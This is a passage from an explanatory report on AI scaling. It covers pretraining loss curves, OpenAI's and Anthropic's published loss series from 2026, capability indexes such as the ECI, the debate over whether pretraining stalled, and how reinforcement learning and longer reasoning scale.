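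In those experiments, even forecasting the loss took a lot of work. The team fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million, which is tiny by current standards. They varied the hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they found no usable scaling law. With 64 they could see one, and with 256 it became accurate. Larger models were less sensitive to these choices. The share of settings that came close to the best result rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. A developer can therefore misjudge a new design because it tuned its small models badly. Predicting ability from loss adds a further risk, since developers often change their training data from one generation to the next, and the correspondence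 between loss and ability doesn't cover that case.

Another approach leaves out the loss and goes straight from compute to test scores. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked what score a developer can hope for with a given amount of pretraining compute. They gathered results for about 5,000 models on six benchmarks, or standard tests, and evaluated more than 2,000 further models themselves. Most were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For each benchmark, the team fitted a curve meant to lie above 98% of the models at any level of compute:

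score = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + bz))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of the pretraining compute, y₀ is the lowest score on the curve, and y₀ + L is the highest. The constants a and b set where the curve rises and how steeply. The curve is S-shaped, so successive tenfold increases in compute raise the score a little at first, then a lot, then a little again as it nears its ceiling.

At 10²⁴ FLOP, less than twice Chinchilla's training compute, the attainable score on the curves is 83% for a test of following instructions, 54% for hard competition mathematics and 42% for graduate-level science questions. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the curves last by fitting them to models from one period and checking them against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics the curve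 kept moving up, so developers were getting better results from the same pretraining compute.

This is better evidence about current models than about much larger ones, because the team compared older and newer models only where their compute overlapped and didn't test extrapolation to larger budgets. A flat line that ignored compute had an average calibration error of 3.6 percentage points, against 2.2 for the S-curve. Including compute improved the forecasts, but they were already fairly close when based only on roughly what good models score on a benchmark.

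Zhang and colleagues also compared these curves with the scores of base models, which have had pretraining but no later training. Base models came close to the curve on a test of broad knowledge but fell well short on mathematics and instruction-following. Larger base models sometimes scored below smaller ones, while the best results after further training rose much more steadily with compute. Pretraining seems to determine how well a model can perform after further training more than how well it performs immediately, and how much later training adds depends on the task.

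### When the loss falls and the score stays flat

*Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (Marín, 2025) describes an extreme case. Marín tested two families of open-weight models, OPT and Pythia, with 70 million to 30 billion parameters. On multiple-choice mathematics questions from MMLU, accuracy stayed between 19.2% and 20.4% while the loss fell by 31%. Random guessing would score 25%. But on plain arithmetic, accuracy rose from 2.4% to 31% as the loss fell. Marín concludes that these models hit a ceiling on tasks that need knowledge and became more confident in wrong answers.

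At least part of this has a simpler explanation. Marín measured the loss on the correct answers to the test questions, not on general text, and it fell from 3.1 to 2.1. A model that gave each of the four options a probability of 25% would have a loss of 1.39, which is better than even the best of these models. If the answers were single letters, the falling loss may only mean that larger models were more likely to produce a letter at all. The score would also stay flat if the models always picked the same letter, because it would equal the share of questions for which that letter is correct.

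In a separate experiment, Marín also gives two of the same OPT models scores of 44% and 50% on MMLU, and he doesn't explain why they are so much higher. He ran the tests in January 2024, on models that were already dated, and leaves open whether the pattern applies to other designs. Zhang and colleagues' results make a general ceiling on mathematics unlikely. But Marín's study does show that loss can fall over a wide range of model sizes without measurable progress on a task. A flat stretch like this could be a ceiling or the early part of a curve that rises later, as in the shop example, and researchers need results from stronger models to find out which.

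### Which abilities appeared at which loss?

Developers rarely publish the losses of their best models, but OpenAI did in November 2026, in a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He wanted developers to agree on common limits based partly on loss. The post covers 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured their losses on held-out code from its own codebase, so they can't be compared with Chinchilla's 1.94, which comes from different text. The loss has fallen much faster since early 2026, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) discusses this change.

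Pachocki lists what the models could do as their loss, which he calls log-perplexity, fell. The last column converts each loss into a typical probability, as in the Chinchilla example.

| Loss | Model | What appeared, according to Pachocki | Probability of the right token (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation | 37% |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Productive step-by-step reasoning | 40% |
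| Below 0.8 | Recent models | "Transformative capabilities" in fields such as cybersecurity and mathematics | Above 45% |
| About 0.76 | A model he does not name | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems | 47% |

The probabilities rise by ten percentage points in all, and they give no sign of a move from conversation to mathematical research. Pachocki admits that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these values. He expects more abilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know which. Eliezer Yudkowsky says that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which values.

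His comment appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a blog post that welcomes the data but doubts some of Pachocki's conclusions. Mowshowitz accepts that loss and mathematical ability improved together, but points out that almost everything about these models was improving at the same time. Better training after pretraining may partly explain the jump in mathematics. The same series partly supports this doubt, because GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, a much weaker model released almost three years earlier. Pachocki also notes that letting a model reason at length greatly increases its abilities without lowering its loss.

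Equal reductions in loss may not bring equal gains in ability either. Pachocki expects small reductions to bring larger leaps in ability as models approach the floor, the lowest loss possible, but nobody knows the floor for OpenAI's test data. If it were 0.60, the fall from 0.99 to 0.91 would have removed about a fifth of the loss above the floor, and the fall from 0.80 to 0.76, though only half as large, would have removed about a fifth of what remained. If it were 0.30, the second fall would have removed only 8%.

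Comparisons between models also depend on how they split text into tokens. OpenAI changed its method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published series may not correct for the change. If the newer tokens are longer on average, each is harder to predict, and the later models would look worse than they are.

A later Microsoft result avoids this difficulty. Its MAI-2 Base model has a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test data with the same tokens, close to that of the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If loss largely determines ability, the two models should be about equally capable after similar further training. Comparing them would test Pachocki's claim better than another point on OpenAI's curve, because the two companies reached about the same loss with different methods.

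### Putting many tests on one scale

Comparing loss with ability across many models requires a single number for ability. Epoch AI produces one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), by combining results from many benchmarks. A plain average would be unfair, because developers don't run every model on every test, and a model that took only easy tests would come out ahead. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a short guide to the method, explains that the index uses item response theory, a technique that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. In a common version, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

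1 / (1 + e^−a(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The constant a sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer program searches for the values of C, D and a that best match all the known scores together.

Suppose two imaginary benchmarks have difficulties of 120 and 150, both with a = 0.1. A model with a capability of 130 should score 73% on the easier one and 12% on the harder one. A model with a capability of 140 should score 88% and 27%. If a third model has taken only the harder test and scored 50%, its estimated capability is 150, and the formula implies it would have scored about 95% on the easier one. In this way the method can place models that have no test in common on the same scale, provided that other models connect the tests by taking more than one of them.

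Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses its own version of Epoch's index. This version, called AECI, adds internal benchmarks to the public ones. Models are less likely to have seen unpublished questions in training, but outsiders can't check those questions. A model's scores on the two indexes may also differ because they draw on different tests.

The scale of either index is set by convention. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty leaves the expected scores unchanged, so a model with 150 points is not 15% more capable than one with 130. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y…*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the ECI to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 need not be the same gain in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The post adds that the index measures a tendency to score well on benchmarks, which is only a distorted reflection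 of general capability. The ranking of two models is therefore more reliable than the size of the gap between them, especially when the gap is large.

### Models with equal loss and unequal ability

Less than two weeks after OpenAI's post, Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Jared Kaplan led the 2020 scaling study at OpenAI and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. He calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can be used to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But he points out that loss measures only the base model, so it doesn't reflect any later reinforcement learning.

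Kaplan set the losses beside AECI scores. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports these figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The loss of o3 is only 0.002 lower than GPT-4o's, but its score is 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores 12 points lower than o3. Similarly, the scores of Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were 130, 133 and 140, with almost no difference in loss. A rule restricting models with a loss below 0.89 would have applied to GPT-4.5 but not to the more capable o3.

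The index's units are arbitrary, but o3 would still rank above GPT-4.5 on any scale that kept the models in the same order. The choice of tests could matter more. An index with many mathematics and programming problems favours models trained to solve them, and GPT-4.5 might do better on an index that gave more weight to writing or general knowledge.

Kaplan's figures are still compatible with loss tracking the strength of a base model. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 had the reasoning training of o1 and o3, and the one with the lower loss scored ten points higher. One pair is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the correspondence between loss and ability that Lourie and colleagues assume. A forecaster who knows only the loss can make a reasonable guess about a base model's ability but may be far off about the product that a developer builds from it.

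The two measures can also improve together. Kaplan's charts include an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, reports that the model's loss is sharply lower, and that its capability score is well above that of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Neither number shows how much of the gain came from pretraining and how much from later training.

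## Did pretraining stall, and what changed in 2026?

The falling loss curves of late 2026 contradicted the belief, common in the industry for two years, that pretraining had hit a wall. This "wall" could mean several things. The strongest claim was that larger training runs no longer lowered the loss by as much as the scaling laws predict. A weaker one was that the loss still fell as predicted but the models were hardly more useful. It was also possible that developers had stopped making their training runs much larger, in which case nobody had tested the scaling laws any further.

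### How the belief in a wall arose

In November 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that Orion, the large model OpenAI was preparing, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Other news organisations soon published similar reports about Google and Anthropic. The reports relied largely on unnamed sources and didn't include the models' losses, so readers couldn't tell what kind of limit the developers had reached.

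The following month, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, OpenAI co-founder and former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever said that pretraining as researchers knew it would end. He argued that computing power keeps growing while there is only one internet to train on, and compared its text to a fossil fuel. His argument is consistent with the limit that the Chinchilla formula sets when the text runs out, but it doesn't show that any developer had reached that limit by 2024.

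OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it disappointed many users. Transformer's late 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI itself thought GPT-4.5 was worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model.

GPT-5 is weak evidence about the returns to scale, although it seemed to confirm the doubts that summer. Earlier GPT generations had each been roughly 100 times larger than the last, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had probably used less pretraining compute for it than for GPT-4.5, so GPT-5 doesn't show what a larger run would have achieved.

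OpenAI had practical reasons to hold back. By You's estimate, it owned about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied at least 200,000 of them for months. Transformer also gives a much higher estimate, based on GPT-4. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 older chips for 90 to 100 days. The newer chips are about three times as good, so a run 100 times larger would take about 800,000 of them. Both figures are rough, but even 200,000 chips would have been 40% of OpenAI's supply, which it also needed for experiments and serving customers.

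Reinforcement learning for reasoning offered similar gains at a small fraction of the cost, so OpenAI could release a better model that summer without a larger pretraining run. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, wrote that pretraining "isn't dead" and was on hold until these cheaper gains ran down. In You's view, the old pace had been unrealistic anyway. Training a model 100 times larger every two years requires computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, and even a three-year interval requires nearly fivefold annual growth.

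The performance of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is harder to explain by a shortage of chips. According to Transformer, xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought xAI had tried to "brute force" a result with money while its rivals improved their methods. If he is right, Grok 4 is an example of compute failing to make up for weak methods. But we can't tell from test scores whether the model's loss fell as scaling laws predicted, and xAI published no series of losses to check.

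### What OpenAI's loss series shows

OpenAI's series of 13 models, published in November 2026, lets outsiders see the loss itself. The test uses a fixed snapshot of company code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, so a change in loss can't come from a change in the test. Pachocki chose this dataset because his teams rely on it most to judge pretraining progress.

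The series partly supports the claim that pretraining hit a wall, since the loss barely moved between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher and author, interprets the same chart more optimistically in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), writing that pretraining had only become boring while reinforcement learning took most of the attention. The 2026 results support him, but "plateau" describes OpenAI's curve fairly well for the years before that.

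GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same loss, as one would expect if OpenAI built all three on the same base model or on close relatives. The curve may therefore be flat because OpenAI seldom replaced its base model, and not because a new one would have done little to lower the loss. A flat curve does not mean that 13 separate training runs all failed to improve.

Mowshowitz dates the renewed improvement to GPT-5.3, in early 2026. Part of it only returned OpenAI to an earlier level, since GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5 had a year earlier. OpenAI then moved well beyond that level with GPT-5.6 Sol, improved further with GPT-6.2 Astra, and reached a still lower loss with an internal model it had not released.

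In an analysis for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the losses, joined at a breakpoint in February 2026. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year before the breakpoint and about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate. They left out OpenAI's internal model, which nobody outside the company can use, so the steeper line does not depend on it.

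The factor of seven is much less certain than it sounds. METR now puts it at four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written summary on a Swedish technology site. Thirteen data points are few for fitting a trend with a breakpoint, and most of them come before the breakpoint.

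The first line also averages over two different periods. The loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then hardly at all until 2026. Without GPT-3.5, the first line's slope would be close to zero and the ratio would be much larger than seven, even though the 2026 models would be the same.

The dates on the chart also matter, because they are mostly release dates. If a laboratory's methods improve steadily but it keeps one base model for three years before replacing it, its chart will show a long flat stretch followed by a sudden drop. OpenAI's curve looks rather like this, so it can't by itself show that research on pretraining sped up in 2026.

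Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI. One reason may be that Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies use different test data, so the slopes of their loss curves can't be compared directly.

METR found no matching break in the ECI or the METR Capability Index. Three of its researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggest this is because models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, such as a long chain of reasoning before an answer. Improvements in this skill raise benchmark scores, so scores could have risen steadily through the flat years while the base model stayed much the same. The faster fall in loss would then have replaced these improvements as a source of progress, leaving the overall trend unchanged. METR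 published the idea as a research note, which it reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

### Could the break be a measurement artifact?

Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about the costs of scaling AI, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from the way the company measured it. Mowshowitz, who mentions the concern, thinks it is unlikely but possible. He adds that OpenAI admits its held-out dataset is small.

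A small test set is a limited problem when comparing models. If a snapshot happens to contain unusually difficult code, every model's loss rises, so much of the error cancels out. But even if a small sample represents its own kind of text well, the results may not apply to other kinds.

A change in the training data could distort the curve more. A developer who puts more code into the training mix will usually get a lower loss on code, but the model may not improve as much at anything else. Raschka gives choosing the share of code as an example of the dull work behind some gains in pretraining. Pachocki similarly says that GPT-2's and GPT-3's losses on code are a poor guide to their general abilities because of what OpenAI trained them on. If OpenAI greatly increased the share of code in the training data for its 2026 models, part of the drop in loss would reflect specialisation in code.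 Measuring losses on ordinary prose as well would help settle this.

Newer models may also have been trained on more text that closely resembles the test code. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base roughly matched GPT-5.6 Sol on the same data, which is some evidence that this isn't the main explanation, if Microsoft kept the test data out of its training. But one model can't confirm when OpenAI's fall happened or how steep it was.

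OpenAI may also not have corrected the series for its change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, after GPT-4. Suppose the new tokenizer needs 5% fewer tokens for the same code. A model that predicts the code as well as before would have the same total loss spread over fewer tokens, so its average loss would be about 5% higher. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then be equivalent to 0.859 on the old tokens, and loss would have fallen by about 0.05 over the years when it appears flat.

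OpenAI made this change in 2024, so it can't have caused the drop that began in 2026. An uncorrected series would understate progress in earlier years and make the later acceleration look sharper than it was.

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, suggested that companies may need to report bits per byte instead. This measure is the total error over a text divided by the text's size in bytes, which is the same for every tokenizer. Microsoft's loss of 0.819 per token is 1.18 bits, or about 0.30 bits per byte if the average token covered four bytes. Reporting bits per byte would remove the tokenizer problem, but companies would still have to agree on a test text.

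### How large a gain does the fall represent?

A scaling law can convert the seemingly small fall from 0.91 to 0.76 into a more useful quantity, effective compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods and data. If a new method halves the compute needed to reach a given loss, a developer who adopts it has twice the effective compute with the same chips.

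Suppose the reducible loss falls with effective compute as it does on the published Chinchilla constants, with an exponent of about 0.15. The required increase is then

((0.91 − E) / (0.76 − E))^(1/0.15)

where E is the floor. With a floor of 0.5, the reducible loss falls from 0.41 to 0.26, a ratio of 1.58. Raising that to the power 1/0.15 gives an increase of about 20 times. The table repeats the calculation for other floors and for the Chinchilla refit's exponent of 0.178. All of these figures are illustrative arithmetic, and neither OpenAI nor METR has published them.

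| Assumed floor | Reducible loss, start and end | Increase in effective compute, exponent 0.15 | Increase in effective compute, exponent 0.178 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.51 to 0.36 | About 10 times | About 7 times |
| 0.5 | 0.41 to 0.26 | About 20 times | About 13 times |
| 0.6 | 0.31 to 0.16 | About 80 times | About 40 times |
| 0.7 | 0.21 to 0.06 | About 4,200 times | About 1,100 times |

Because the floor is unknown, the loss series alone can't show whether the gain was tenfold or a thousandfold. The exponents come from DeepMind's training runs on general text, and the exponent for OpenAI's code may differ. A floor of 0.7 looks unlikely because it would leave OpenAI almost no room for improvement, and Pachocki expects models to reach 0.68 to 0.70.

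The same arithmetic gives some support to the strongest version of the wall claim. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, but half a step in version number would have meant about ten times the compute if the old trend held. GPT-4's loss was 0.91, and with a floor of 0.6, ten times the compute should have lowered it to about 0.82. Better methods developed over those two years should have lowered it further, but GPT-4.5's loss was 0.876.

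The tokenizer could explain much of this shortfall. If GPT-4.5 used 5% fewer tokens than GPT-4 for the same code, its loss per GPT-4 token would be about 0.83, close to the prediction for compute alone. OpenAI may also have used less than ten times the compute, or the exponent for code may be lower than 0.15. GPT-4.5 may well have improved too little to justify such a large run, but we can't conclude from the published numbers that a scaling law broke.

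### More chips, better methods or better data?

In a footnote to Pachocki's post, OpenAI attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and a smaller part to automation, though AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of its newest models. OpenAI did not say how it divided the credit between research and compute. METR, by contrast, thinks AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

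New chips may have contributed. In the LessWrong discussion *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a commenter predicted that training compute would keep growing until 2026, when AI companies would complete their first one-gigawatt data centres, and that the effect would be visible in the models trained there. Transformer reports that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, began operating in late 2025, shortly before the loss started to fall. The timing fits, but it doesn't show which chips trained which model. You didn't expect a new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027.

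Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute instead of dates on the horizontal axis, which would separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods and data. If the 2026 models lay on the same line as the earlier ones, larger runs would explain the improvement, whereas better methods or data would explain it if the new models lay well below that line.

Anthropic's Kaplan states that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many used far less, as IT之家 reports. That is under a tenth of what the old GPT trend implied for 2025. Anthropic therefore released strong models throughout the year without the enormous runs that earlier forecasts had assumed. But the statement doesn't cover every model, and the exceptions may include the largest ones, so it doesn't show how much compute Anthropic used to reach its lowest losses.

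#### How quickly methods improve

Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute developers need to reach a fixed level of performance. Epoch AI has estimated that it improves about threefold a year. In December 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published an analysis with a far higher estimate.

These estimates differ partly because researchers count different things. A developer who wants to match last year's best model can train on that model's answers and copy methods that others have already tested. This makes catching up very cheap, but it helps the leading company less. Estimates also depend on whether researchers include better data and whether they compare models by loss or by test scores.

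About three and a half years passed between GPT-4's release and OpenAI's model with a loss of 0.76. At the lower rate of three times a year, better methods alone would multiply effective compute by about 47 over that period, which lies between the 20 and 80 calculated above. They would then explain the whole fall in loss since GPT-4 without any acceleration in research. OpenAI would merely have put several years of improvements into its base models within one year, which would fit its mention of long-term investments. However, this would leave none of the fall to be explained by larger training runs, so either the rate or the exponent is probably too high for this series, or the floor is above 0.6.

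The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible on standard hardware, shows how such gains accumulate. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, they have cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. No single breakthrough was needed. The 33-fold speedup came from 82 recorded steps, each of which made training a little over 4% faster on average.

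METR estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work, worth about $2,500, though it stresses that this estimate is very uncertain. At that rate, the full gain would have cost less than $1 million. The same improvement would cost a company more for its largest model, because testing an idea at that scale requires far more compute. The contest also measures time, so some of its gains come from keeping the chips busier rather than from reducing the number of operations.

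#### Separating the data from the model

Most estimates of efficiency combine improvements in model design with improvements in training text. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Jerry Han tried to separate the two in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one openly published model recipe and one public collection of text. The recipes, which covered network design and training method, ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The text ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger and more carefully filtered collection.

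Patel and Han then trained models on combinations of recipes and text from different years, at several levels of compute. Pairing a 2019 recipe with 2025 text shows what the newer text adds, and the reverse pairing shows what the newer recipe adds. Because the training data varied, they compared the models by average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, rather than by loss on one fixed text. They repeated runs with different random starting points to reduce the noise.

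At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer text improved scores as much as using 12.0 times the compute, and the newer recipes as much as using 3.7 times. The two gains were mostly independent. Fixed effects for text and recipe, added together, accounted for 88% of the variation in scores, so a better recipe generally helped whatever text the model was trained on. Multiplied together, the gains equal about 44 times the compute over six years, or 1.9 times a year. This is well below Epoch AI's rate, though the two estimates measure different things.

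The experiment was very small. Its largest budget was about a twelfth of the compute needed to train the imaginary one-billion-parameter model described earlier, and a ten-millionth of 10²⁶ FLOP. Patel and Han warn against concluding that research on model design matters little. Many of the most important results of that research made large training runs possible, by keeping the calculation stable or fitting it into the chips' memory. A small model that already trains without trouble gains almost nothing from them.

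Careful filtering may also matter less for frontier models. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, but a large one may be able to learn from almost anything. Developers now train some models on up to about 2,000 tokens per parameter, 100 times the Chinchilla ratio. A developer who filtered aggressively would have to repeat the remaining text dozens of times, and Patel and Han cite evidence that this works worse than using a larger collection of lower average quality.

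If better text has nevertheless been the main source of progress, Sutskever's concern about a single internet becomes more serious, because developers can improve their selection from a fixed stock of text only so many times. They might extend the stock with synthetic data, which is text that models write for training other models. Patel and Han did not test how well this works. They have no particular reason to think the gains from synthetic data are limited, but they point out that the main driver of pretraining progress would stall if those gains were limited. Pachocki's post does not break down the training data of the 2026 models, so it doesn't show whether synthetic text has already helped OpenAI get past the limits of the existing stock.

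## What do reinforcement learning and longer reasoning add, and at what cost?

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, yet o3 is far more capable. OpenAI produced the difference by using compute for reinforcement learning (RL) and for long reasoning before each reply. OpenAI pays for the training once, but the reasoning adds to the cost of every answer.

### What OpenAI's first reasoning model showed

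OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. The announcement included two charts of its accuracy on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school pupils. On one chart accuracy rose with the compute spent on RL, and on the other with the compute spent on reasoning. Both charts showed compute on a logarithmic axis, and the points on each lay close to a straight line, so each tenfold increase in compute added about the same number of percentage points.

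OpenAI left the numbers off both horizontal axes. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord concludes from the spacing of the marks that each axis covers a roughly hundredfold range. Over that range, more reasoning raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, and more RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. The lines can't stay straight for long, since no model can score above 100%. Ord presumes they are the middle of longer S-shaped curves.

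The charts also covered only one kind of task. Soon after o1's release, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor wrote in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that they expected longer reasoning to help most where answers are clearly right or wrong, as in mathematics and programming. The early results fitted this. Compared with GPT-4o, o1 did much better on exams in mathematics and physics, somewhat better in biology, and hardly any better in English. If a model hasn't learned the idioms of a rare language, longer reasoning won't supply them.

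Developers can also spend inference compute on many separate attempts at the same problem. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, ten attempts have a 40% chance of producing at least one right answer, and 100 attempts have a 99% chance. Developers still need a way to pick out the right answer. Suppose an automatic checker accepts every right answer but also accepts 5% of the wrong ones. If the model keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer, that answer has only a 51% chance of being right, no matter how many attempts the model can make.

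Narayanan and colleagues found a similar limit in realistic programming tasks. With a slightly imperfect checker, performance often peaked after about ten attempts and then got worse. When a problem is too hard for the model, further attempts only make the checker more likely to accept a wrong answer.

### A training curve with a ceiling

Pretraining researchers had years of published scaling laws to work with, but RL researchers had very little. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, carried out the first large study, using more than 400,000 hours of computing on individual graphics processors (GPU-hours). They mainly trained a model with eight billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 problems that they had held back. The share of its attempts that were correct followed an S-shaped curve:

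R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after RL compute C, and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the curve approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, so a lower C_mid means faster progress. B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model starts at 30%, has a ceiling of 61% and reaches its midpoint after 5,000 GPU-hours, with B equal to 2. The formula then gives these pass rates:

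| RL compute, GPU-hours | Pass rate | Distance below the ceiling, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 36.2% | 24.8 |
| 5,000 | 45.5% | 15.5 |
| 10,000 | 54.8% | 6.2 |
| 20,000 | 59.2% | 1.8 |
| 40,000 | 60.5% | 0.5 |

Well past the midpoint of an RL run's curve, each doubling of compute closes about three-quarters of the remaining gap to the run's maximum pass rate. Doubling pretraining compute removes only about 10% of the reducible loss, according to the published Chinchilla constants. Pass rates and losses are different measures, but the shapes of the two curves matter to developers. Pretraining keeps bringing small gains over many tenfold increases in compute, while a given RL run makes most of its gain over a much narrower range, after which more compute adds almost nothing.

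The ceiling applies to a particular model, training set and method, and a developer can raise it by changing any of these. Khatri and colleagues raised it from 52% to 61% in one test by computing the model's last layer with greater numerical precision. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger model also had a higher ceiling, and it surpassed the smaller model's results using a sixth of the RL compute. Many other changes that researchers had thought would improve the final result mainly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling.

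Some methods did better in short runs but had lower ceilings, so a developer who chose between them on early results could pick the wrong one. Fitting the curve helps avoid this mistake. In its longest run, of 100,000 GPU-hours, the team fitted the curve to the first half and closely predicted the second. This is good evidence for forecasts at twice the compute, but planned increases in RL compute have been much larger. The model also practised on the same problems many times, so it may have levelled off partly because it had little left to learn from them.

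*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond what most research groups can afford. Before that point, a straight line on a logarithmic axis fits about as well as the S-curve. Both gave reliable predictions for mathematics up to about twice the compute used for the fit, but were less reliable for programming and planning. The choice between them matters for longer forecasts, because the S-curve levels off at its ceiling while the straight line eventually passes 100%.

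### Why Ord thinks the gains are expensive

Ord's main argument is based on the different slopes of the two o1 charts. Using 100 times as much reasoning raised o1's score from 20% to 80%, but at the slope of the RL chart, the same improvement would take 10,000 times as much RL. A later OpenAI chart covering the training of o1 and o3 supports this estimate. It shows accuracy on a version of AIME rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew roughly 10,000 times.

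RL still seemed to need little compute at first because developers used so little of it. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spent 3.75% as much compute on RL for its R1-Zero model as on pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. The next table sets pretraining compute at 1 and shows how the total grows with each tenfold increase in RL.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase over the row above |
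|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

If the straight line on the o1 chart held throughout, every row would bring the same gain in accuracy. The second row would cost 9% more than the first, but the last would cost more than nine times as much as the one before it. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached the middle row by July 2025. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind. He expected at most one more tenfold increase before cheap RL scaling ended.

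Others have estimated that using 100 times the pretraining compute, about the increase between successive GPT generations, improves a model as much as 1,000 times the reasoning. By Ord's estimate of how RL compares with reasoning, the same improvement would take a millionfold increase in RL. He suggests that RL is so much less efficient because a model may write thousands of tokens to learn only whether its answer was right, whereas in pretraining it learns something from every token.

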